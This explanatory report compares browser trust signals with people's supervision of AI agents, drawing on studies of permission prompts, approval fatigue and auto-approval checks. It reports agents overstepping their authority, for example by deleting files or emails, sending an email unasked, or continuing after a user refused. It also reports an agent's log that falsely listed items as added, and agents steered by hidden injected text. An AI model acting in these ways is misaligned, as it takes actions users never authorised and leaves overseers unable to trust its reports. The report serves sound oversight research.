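A fake bank page has a different domain, so the browser won't use the bank's passkey there. Passing on a challenge from the real bank doesn't help the attacker, because the browser checks the domain of the page the user is on. The user also has no secret to type or read out over the phone. The bank customers who logged in without a padlock or security image would have been just as inattentive with a passkey, but they wouldn't have given a fake page their password.

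Physical security keys use the same domain check. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. Google was reporting on itself and gave no comparison group, but a warning that people have to notice would be unlikely to do as well.

Passkeys can do this because the computer has a record of the domain where the user created the account, so it can check definitively whether the current site matches. A correct check hardly inconveniences the user, since there is rarely a good reason to use one site's login on another. The protection is weaker if the site still accepts a password, because a fake page can collect that instead. A dishonest shop can also offer passkeys for its own domain, so buyers still have to judge the shop for themselves.

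## What is different about judging an agent's action?

Most of an agent's actions, unlike a passkey login, can't be checked against a stored record, so somebody has to judge them. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon, with a flight for under £250 and a hotel near the venue. If the user booked the flight themselves, the browser's signals would concern one fact about the airline's site, such as whether the connection was encrypted. The user would choose the dates and the fare, so they would know what they were buying.

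When the agent finds a flight and asks permission to pay £212 for it, the user has four questions to answer:

1. Who is acting? The request should come from the user's own agent, but an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads.
2. Is the agent competent? It has to get dates, time zones and baggage rules right.
3. Did the user authorise this step? Asking for a flight doesn't cover joining the airline's loyalty scheme.
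4. What will the step do? The ticket may be impossible to change, or have a misspelled name on it.

It is easy to take a true answer to one question as the answer to another:

| Question | True answer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting? | The user's own agent | It has picked a flight in the wrong month |
| Is it competent? | It nearly always finds the right flight | It also signs the user up for a loyalty scheme |
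| Did the user authorise this step? | Yes, they asked for a flight under £250 | The ticket can't be changed, and the conference may move |
| What will the step do? | It will reserve a room with free cancellation | Hidden text on a travel site told the agent to choose that hotel |

People made the same kind of mistake when they took the padlock as a sign that it was safe to enter data.

### How often agents overstep

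There is good evidence that a competent agent can still exceed its authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases of this and turned them into 286 tasks, 26 of them about travel, with simulated apps and accounts. They specified in advance what would complete each task and which actions the user had not authorised. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some of them. The emails were only promotions, but the user had asked for suggestions.

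The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three programs that connect a model to its tools. Agents overreached, meaning they took at least one unauthorised action, in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was 19.1% among runs in which the agent finished the task, so finishing was no evidence that the agent had stayed within its instructions. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks and overreached in about 24% of its runs.

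The 19.2% is a rate for difficult situations, not for everyday use, because the researchers built every task around something that encourages agents to overreach, such as a vague instruction or an urgent item beside the requested one. It is therefore a stretch to conclude, as the paper does, that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go too far in one of them. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed beforehand, so they could have missed others.

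Padlocks and phishing warnings are mainly about attackers, but agents can overreach even when there is no attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with malicious text meant to mislead them. Every agent in the study was working for its real user, so an identity check would have passed all 1,315 runs with overreach. Agents also weren't clearly more careful when overreach would do direct harm. In 91 other pairs, they overreached in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.12).

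Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs when they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% when they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overreach, since agents may ask more often when the limits are easy to see. The question could also come too late. In 68% of the 313 runs where the agent both overreached and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorised action. Another AI model played the user, with instructions to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed, which a real user may do less reliably.

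Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations. Agents overreached at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If every run had carried the same independent risk of 19.2%, they would have done so in about 47%. Overreach therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the system, so an agent that has booked ten flights without trouble may still overstep when it books a hotel.

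Tests of coding agents give a wider range. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four products 500 ordinary requests, such as tidying a folder, in about 7,500 runs. In one example, three of the four products deleted the only copy of a password file along with the rubbish. The overreach rate ran from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and 27.7% in Claude Code. A label that certified only the model would not show this difference.

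It is too early to credit OpenHands, though. Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out, and in Zhang's tests it did only slightly better than the other two programs (18.1%, compared with 19.6% and 19.7%). A person rechecked 50 of the coding runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic rules were not overreach. These false alarms all came from one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), which generated coding scenarios designed to provoke overreach, reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs. The similarity to Zhang's 19.2% is probably a coincidence, because the tasks were different.

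### What carries over from the browser

Two of the problems with browser signals should affect agents too. People read narrow assurances too broadly, and they pay less attention to messages they see repeatedly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found signs of both among people who work in software. They interviewed 18 users of coding agents between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

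A third of those 107 said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Just under half said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved them by default. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums and relied on their own accounts, so actual attention may well be lower.

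People mostly understood their agents through what they could see. In the survey, 74% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67% said they checked its logs or displayed reasoning. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Yet 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different formats, so the gap may not be real. If it is, one plausible explanation is that some people took a visible result as evidence about the steps behind it. A tidy itinerary, for example, doesn't show the traveller which sites received their passport number.

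### Where the comparison breaks down

The agent's user knows the goal, which is an advantage the bank's customers lacked. Spotting a missing padlock takes some knowledge of browsers, but anyone can see that a flight to Lima is wrong for a conference in Lisbon. In Salerno's survey, 67% were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task. Knowing the goal helps less when the user hasn't thought about a detail, such as how far from the venue is too far. Permissions also tend to be broader than goals. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee didn't want.

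An agent's actions also vary more than a browser's signals do. The padlock looked the same on every site, but an agent may ask to read a page in one request and to spend money in the next, so users can save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, and 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This variety might slow habituation, but perhaps not if every request arrives in the same box with the same two buttons, because Vance's team found that habituation can spread between messages that look alike.

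Some actions can be undone. A traveller can cancel a refundable room, but a customer who gives a password to a fake bank can't take it back. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should state whether an action is reversible. The user also has to notice the problem in time, because free cancellation doesn't help a traveller who discovers the wrong hotel on arrival. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people can step in usefully only if they know an agent's limits, see what it does and can control it.

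The clearest evidence that people care about this comes from a small study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026). The researchers watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Task success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
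|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the exception. All 20 students said the riskiest part was that the agent sent it without asking first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, where a user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked for approval before acting. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them.

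The researchers say the agent exceeded its authority, but the task was to write *and send* an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it. The students seem to have authorised the goal without meaning to approve whatever text the agent produced. Similarly, a traveller who says "book me a flight" may not mean to approve whatever ticket the agent chooses.

The email also scored lowest for success, which may explain some of the lost trust. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of another person seeing the result. The students' ratings show when they wanted a preview, but not whether they would have caught a bad email in one.

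Refusal also works differently, because someone who leaves a suspicious website is safe from it, while an agent that can't do something one way may try another. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, so the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. If a traveller refuses a £212 flight because the dates are wrong, the agent may look for a cheaper flight on the same dates.

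Perhaps the most important difference is that the agent often writes the description the user relies on. A browser checks the connection itself to determine whether to show a padlock, and a website can't alter the result. But a model that chooses a flight may also write "refundable flight to Lisbon, £212". If it has misread the fare rules, the description will repeat the mistake. Other software can display the exact payment or command independently of the model, but a correct price doesn't reveal that the ticket is non-refundable. In Salerno's survey, 63% said they had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, which is reasonable but doesn't help them identify a false description.

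### What the new credentials certify

Companies are now attaching credentials to agents and the payments they make. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, argues for them in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He cites the padlock as a precedent, writing that it gave people a reason to trust a stranger's website with their card number. Chrome dropped the padlock because people misread it in much the same way. His proposal for agents is more careful. He calls for proof of the agent's identity, limits set by the user, and a way to trace each action to a person who can withdraw permission.

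Visa (2025) mainly addresses who is acting. Its Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents sign their messages to online shops, so the shops can tell them from malicious bots. VentureBeat reports that Visa vets each agent for trust and reliability before giving it a signing key. The protocol is meant to inform shops rather than travellers, although Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a "Know Your Agent" process that is supposed to tell consumers who acts for them. Visa calls these agents "Visa-approved" in its developer guide. A traveller who saw that phrase beside a ticket might think Visa had approved the purchase.

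Mastercard and Google have introduced Verifiable Intent to show what the user authorised. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the user's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The user must confirm by biometric check that they intend to pay before the agent can buy anything. The record would show that the agent had broken the £250 limit if it paid £300 for the flight. But if the agent paid £212 for a flight that landed after the conference began, the record might show only that it had followed its instructions.

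Even the word "intent" is ambiguous. Visa's protocol has an "Agent Intent" field for whether the agent intends to look at a product or buy it, whereas Mastercard's record is about what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, separates three questions more clearly: whether the user authorised a purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, and a new version lets agents pay when the user isn't present, following instructions the user approved earlier. The traveller would then have no prompt to read, and their protection would depend on how well they had worded those instructions.

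PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, is planning a service that would let companies handling a payment look up what the customer authorised. PYMNTS also found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

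As evidence of competence, *AgentDID* (2026) proposes a signed credential that lists an agent's test scores. Its sample credential shows 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, and a separate score of 0.75 for online shopping. Such scores would help a user compare agents, but in Zhang's study the systems that finished more tasks were no less likely to overreach. Similarly, even if a "verified" label proved that a booking tool came from the airline, the agent could still use the tool to buy the wrong ticket. As with TRUSTe's seals, the value of these labels also depends on how strictly the issuer checks.

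A search for experiments on how users read these credentials found none, though some may exist. The nearest evidence concerns other AI labels. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined AI-written study materials labelled as expert-checked. Students trusted the label because they knew the checker from their tutorials, so an unfamiliar company's label may not be trusted as much. The study also warns that a label can stay in place after the checking becomes careless.

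In an experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels disclosing that an AI system tended to flatter its users. The labels lowered trust in the system by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. To test a "verified" badge, researchers would therefore have to count how many correct and incorrect bookings people refused with and without it, not just ask whether people trusted the agent.

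## How often do people catch a harmful action when an agent asks permission?

The AI company Anthropic showed one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 people in a coding study, and only 13.6% refused it. People do better when they know to look for threats. In an online game about approving an agent's commands, players caught about two thirds of the dangerous ones. Neither study reports the overall rate at which people refused safe commands, so the results don't show how well people tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

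### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. The company hired the testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

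Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and allowed only 6 that they refused. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
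|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added little as a backup to the check, because they refused only 5% of the harmful commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Stopping every command that either the check blocked or the testers refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

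Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like the habituation that Vance's team found with app permissions. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when that command appeared. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. They may also have reasonably decided, after 50 harmless commands, that the agent was safe.

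### What the experiment leaves open

Random error is a minor problem with so many testers, since the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%. The missing false refusal rate is a bigger problem, because d′ depends on it. The testers' d′ would be 1.23 if they refused 1% of safe commands, 0.78 if they refused 3%, and 0 if they refused 13.6%. In all three cases c is at least 1.1, so they leaned strongly towards approving. The check can't have reached 89% by blocking everything, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions in a test on Anthropic employees' work.

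Testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose database is at risk has more reason to read a command. In the 2007 bank experiment, people playing a role ignored more security clues than people using their own accounts. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Real users do let serious harm through. Among manually approved sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This isn't a catch rate, because it leaves out the harmful actions that users refused.

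Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone catches about one danger in seven or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. If some people are reliably careful, a company could choose them to supervise its agents' riskiest work.

It is also hard to know how difficult the test was. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them. It describes the participants as professional testers, but Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic's chart labels them paid developers. Willison found it easy to believe that the check does better than people who are constantly approving actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the commands.

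Anthropic makes the check and published this result when announcing that the check would become the default, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the study's design to explain. The result applies to people who click through prompts while doing other work. In its March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

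### What Claude Code's users approve and skip

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users approve 97% of these prompts. The March post put the figure at 93%, though Anthropic may have measured the two differently.

Anthropic sees the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because the careful and the careless reviewer in the 200-prompt example both approved 97% of prompts. The experiment is better evidence, since it suggests that people approve most of the dangerous commands.

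Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. About 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

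A quarter of the sessions had no permission prompts, so people had no chance to refuse dangerous commands in them. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the other sessions, they would catch about 10% overall, assuming dangerous commands were equally common in both groups.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. The researchers note that people accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One developer told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The 290 reports can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, since few people report sessions where nothing went wrong.

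Skipping prompts isn't always careless, because some people supervise in other ways. Several of Salerno's interviewees paid less attention to prompts when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work without approving each step but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Interrupting works well for mistakes that develop slowly, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

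### Why people reject more plans than single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, but the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they judge plans better.

A plan gives people more to judge than a single command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, while plans and previews of file changes contain the most information. One plan can also cover dozens of actions, so people probably see fewer plans than command prompts and have less chance to get used to them.

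People can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger. If an agent proposes a six-step plan for adding a login page to a website, the user may reject it because they prefer a different design or have just remembered a requirement. Rejecting the plan is easy at this point because the agent hasn't started and can revise it. But refusing one command halfway through the job holds up the work, and the agent may just try a different command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say whether they are refusing a single action or the whole approach.

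People who rejected plans at random could produce the same 39%. To measure how well people judge plans, researchers would have to put known flaws into some plans, then count how many flawed plans people approve and how many sound ones they reject.

People may not judge an agent's approach independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the merits of the options can't explain the agreement. The analysts seem to have left much of the judgement to the agent, though they weren't necessarily wrong to follow it, since decisions like these often have more than one reasonable answer.

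### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game published on the website Scale X. The player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock, and loses points for approving threats or blocking safe commands. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands across 409,000 decisions, but the average player still missed one in three.

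| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running hostile code | Installing a package with a lookalike name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading the user's cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players often missed threats that looked routine. The one they missed most was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze", and players could see in the agent's log, just above the prompt, that the script also sent data to an outside server. The game had three threats of this kind, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same problem in practice, with 31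 of its 290 reports describing a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Players also refused harmless commands that looked alarming. 45% blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes files that the project can rebuild, while 35% blocked `npm run analyze`, which hid data theft. Wauters picked out this safe command because people blocked it so often, so most safe commands were probably blocked less. But the comparison suggests that players often judged a command by how it looked.

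Wauters doesn't give an overall false refusal rate, but does show that some of the best catch rates came from cautious players who also blocked many safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Some of the misses may not have been mistakes. The game counted reading `.zshrc`, a file of personal settings, as a threat, and 45.9% of players allowed it. Some developers keep passwords in that file, so the right answer depends on whose computer it is.

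Wauters excluded players who blocked every command. Among the rest, miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a game, however many commands the player got through. The rise could be an early sign of fatigue, but Wauters suggests that players may also have rushed as time ran out.

### What the share of threats can explain

Players of the game caught nearly five times the share of threats that Anthropic's testers did. This is probably partly because a third of the game's commands were threats, so it made sense to be suspicious. Someone who has approved 50 safe commands in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be safe too.

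Signal detection theory can show how much this might matter. To do the least total harm, a reviewer should set the threshold at

c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the number of safe prompts for each dangerous one, multiplied by the harm of a needless refusal and divided by the harm of a missed danger. The game had about 1.9 safe commands for every threat. If only one command in 50 is dangerous, there are 49. Moving from 1.9 to 49 raises the best value of c by 3.2/d′, which is 1.6 for a reviewer whose d′ is 2. Going from the players' catch rate of 66% to the testers' 13.6% takes a rise of about 1.5. So the same reviewer could produce both results just by adjusting sensibly to how rare danger was.

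This probably isn't the whole explanation. Because the formula divides by d′, rarity should matter less when a danger is easy to recognise. Players in the game caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands. A reviewer with a d′ of 4 who did as well in the game should still catch about 65% when one command in 50 is dangerous. Unless Anthropic's commands were harder to recognise than its description implies, many of the testers who approved them probably hadn't read them properly. They may have stopped reading because danger was so rare.

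The two studies also gave people different jobs. Players only judged commands, while the testers were trying to get through a coding session. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) also gave people only judging to do. They asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe, and counted both the unsafe requests people approved and the safe ones they refused. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8.3% of the safe ones, a d′ of 1.26.

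| Study | What people were doing | Share of requests that were dangerous | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Taking part in a coding study | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Wauters | Playing a game about spotting threats | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Reviewing requests | 50% | 45% | 8.3% |

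The volunteers did better than Anthropic's testers even though the prompts the volunteers saw often left out evidence they needed. Two thirds of the unsafe requests looked harmless by themselves. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved person after putting forbidden data in it. Half of the volunteers' decisions took more than 16 seconds, so most volunteers were probably reading the prompts. The d′ is a rough estimate because there were only 20 volunteers, and it describes people who had no other work to do.

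People notice very few threats when they aren't looking for them, even when repeated prompts haven't tired them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do ordinary tasks with compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent recommend the wrong job candidate. The researchers told people to concentrate on the task and asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual.

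When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed a problem. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every response, and 25% with an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious. These figures include people who answered "unsure". They aren't comparable with the catch rates in the table, because participants weren't approving individual actions. But three quarters of people missed the problem even with a well-timed interruption, so telling users to be careful is unlikely to make them as alert as the players of a game about threats.

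### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist these designs better alone or while supervising an agent. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people without telling them what the study was about.

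Each person did eight tasks alone, such as buying a product or posting a comment. For another eight, they watched a recording of Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, doing the task. They could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting the video play, or object by skipping it. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions to reduce the effects of practice and tiredness.

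Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues' table of results shows higher avoidance with supervision in ten tasks, the same in four and lower in two, although they write that supervision helped in 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could change a task's result in that condition by about nine percentage points.

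The agent may deserve much of the credit. When the researchers tested Operator by itself on the same websites, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 websites, someone who let the video play without paying attention would probably have avoided the manipulation too. The five where Operator asked are a better test of the supervisor:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
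|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looked compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People did better in four of these five tasks when supervising the agent than when working alone, with an average of 54% compared with 33%. The agent's questions may have helped, perhaps by making people stop at the right moment. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, but the manipulation still succeeded in nearly half of these cases.

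People avoided more dark patterns when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, but they more often reported no awareness of a dark pattern (66% of cases, compared with 59%). Several had looked only at what the agent selected. One said of the other products on the page, "I did not even see other ones." The display made supervision harder by putting the agent's plan and actions in separate panels. Eight people described switching between the two, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

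Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. People often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulation they hadn't recognised. Every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure how often the same people would have stopped the agent on websites without one.

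## Do plans, activity logs and decision summaries help people find an agent's errors?

Displays of an agent's work can save reviewers time and make them consider more options, but there is little evidence so far that they help people find more errors. In the most direct test, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers whether they used an ordinary activity log or a display designed to improve on it. With the new display, they were also more confident about the errors they missed.

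Plans, activity logs and decision summaries cover a whole job, while a permission prompt covers one action. A plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, so the user can correct them before the agent acts. An activity log records the agent's steps, usually with its reasons and screenshots, which the user can read during or after the job. A decision summary gives the information someone needs to judge the result, such as the agent's sources or assumptions.

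### One food order, three displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked a web-browsing agent to put a pizza in an online cart, and also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two.

A plan for this order might have read "add the pizza, the garlic puffs and the fries". Reading it carefully would not have revealed the error, because the agent made the mistake while carrying out the plan. The log covered that step, but its entry was false, and a summary based on the log would have repeated the false entry. The participant had to look at the cart itself to find the error.

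Other errors would have been easier to see. If the agent had intended to order from the wrong restaurant, the plan would have shown it. If it had chosen a large pizza without being asked, the size might have appeared in the log among dozens of entries, and a summary of the agent's choices could have listed it first.

### People trusted good and bad plans alike

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge plans better when they can edit them. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. In one flawed plan, the user wanted two currency exchanges and the agent put both into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so it would make only one of the exchanges.

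About half of the participants could edit the agent's plans, and the others had to accept them. Within each half, some people could also approve or correct each action as the agent worked. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group, so editing the plans did not improve calibration.

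People's trust depended little on the quality of the plan. Averaged over the tasks, participants who could not edit the plans distrusted 13% of the flawed ones (the catch rate) and 13% of the correct ones (the false refusal rate), which gives a d′ of about zero.

This is slightly unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent handled a credit card payment correctly in 78% of fully automatic runs despite a flaw in the plan, so people had some reason to trust it. But the currency plan failed whenever nobody could edit it, and only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

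Editing fixed a few bad plans but also damaged some good ones. The success rate for the currency task rose from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other. But for an alarm-setting task with a correct plan, the success rates were 95% and 89% in the groups without editing, and only 75% and 82% in the groups with it. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort and less confidence.

Of the 717 cases that began with a high-quality plan, 235 (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In one task, the agent had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but tended to choose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 23% of those who could check each action succeeded, compared with 6% of those who couldn't. Checking each action was therefore more useful here than checking the plan, although most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

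Current models would make fewer of these mistakes. They would probably also write more convincing plans, so people might not find the remaining flaws any more easily.

### What people missed in the log

The food order comes from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets users see the plan, a written entry for every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser.

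Participants ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave the agent alone and check its work later. Together, the person and the agent got the wrong result in 1 of 9 food orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes and 10 of 12 price comparisons for an aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

The aquarium task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two people noticed this, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

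Most participants found the log wordy and repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, and some checked further only if it looked wrong. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Logs are even harder to use when an agent works for hours. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. One had confirmed that an agent followed its plan and only later found an error in how it had carried the plan out. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

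The team then built Atlas, which draws an agent's work as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat log and file viewer. Their median rating for the clarity of the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and their median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it, on a 20-point scale. The ordinary log contained the same decisions, but people often couldn't find them.

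These are good results for ease of use, but Suh and colleagues report participants' ratings, not how many errors participants found. The participant who believed the log of the food order might well have rated it clear.

### Three ways to shorten the log

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows showing the agent's main actions in order.
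- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

The researchers prepared the summaries by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers to nine finished tasks were correct. Each design had its own three tasks, two that the agent got wrong and one that it got right. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

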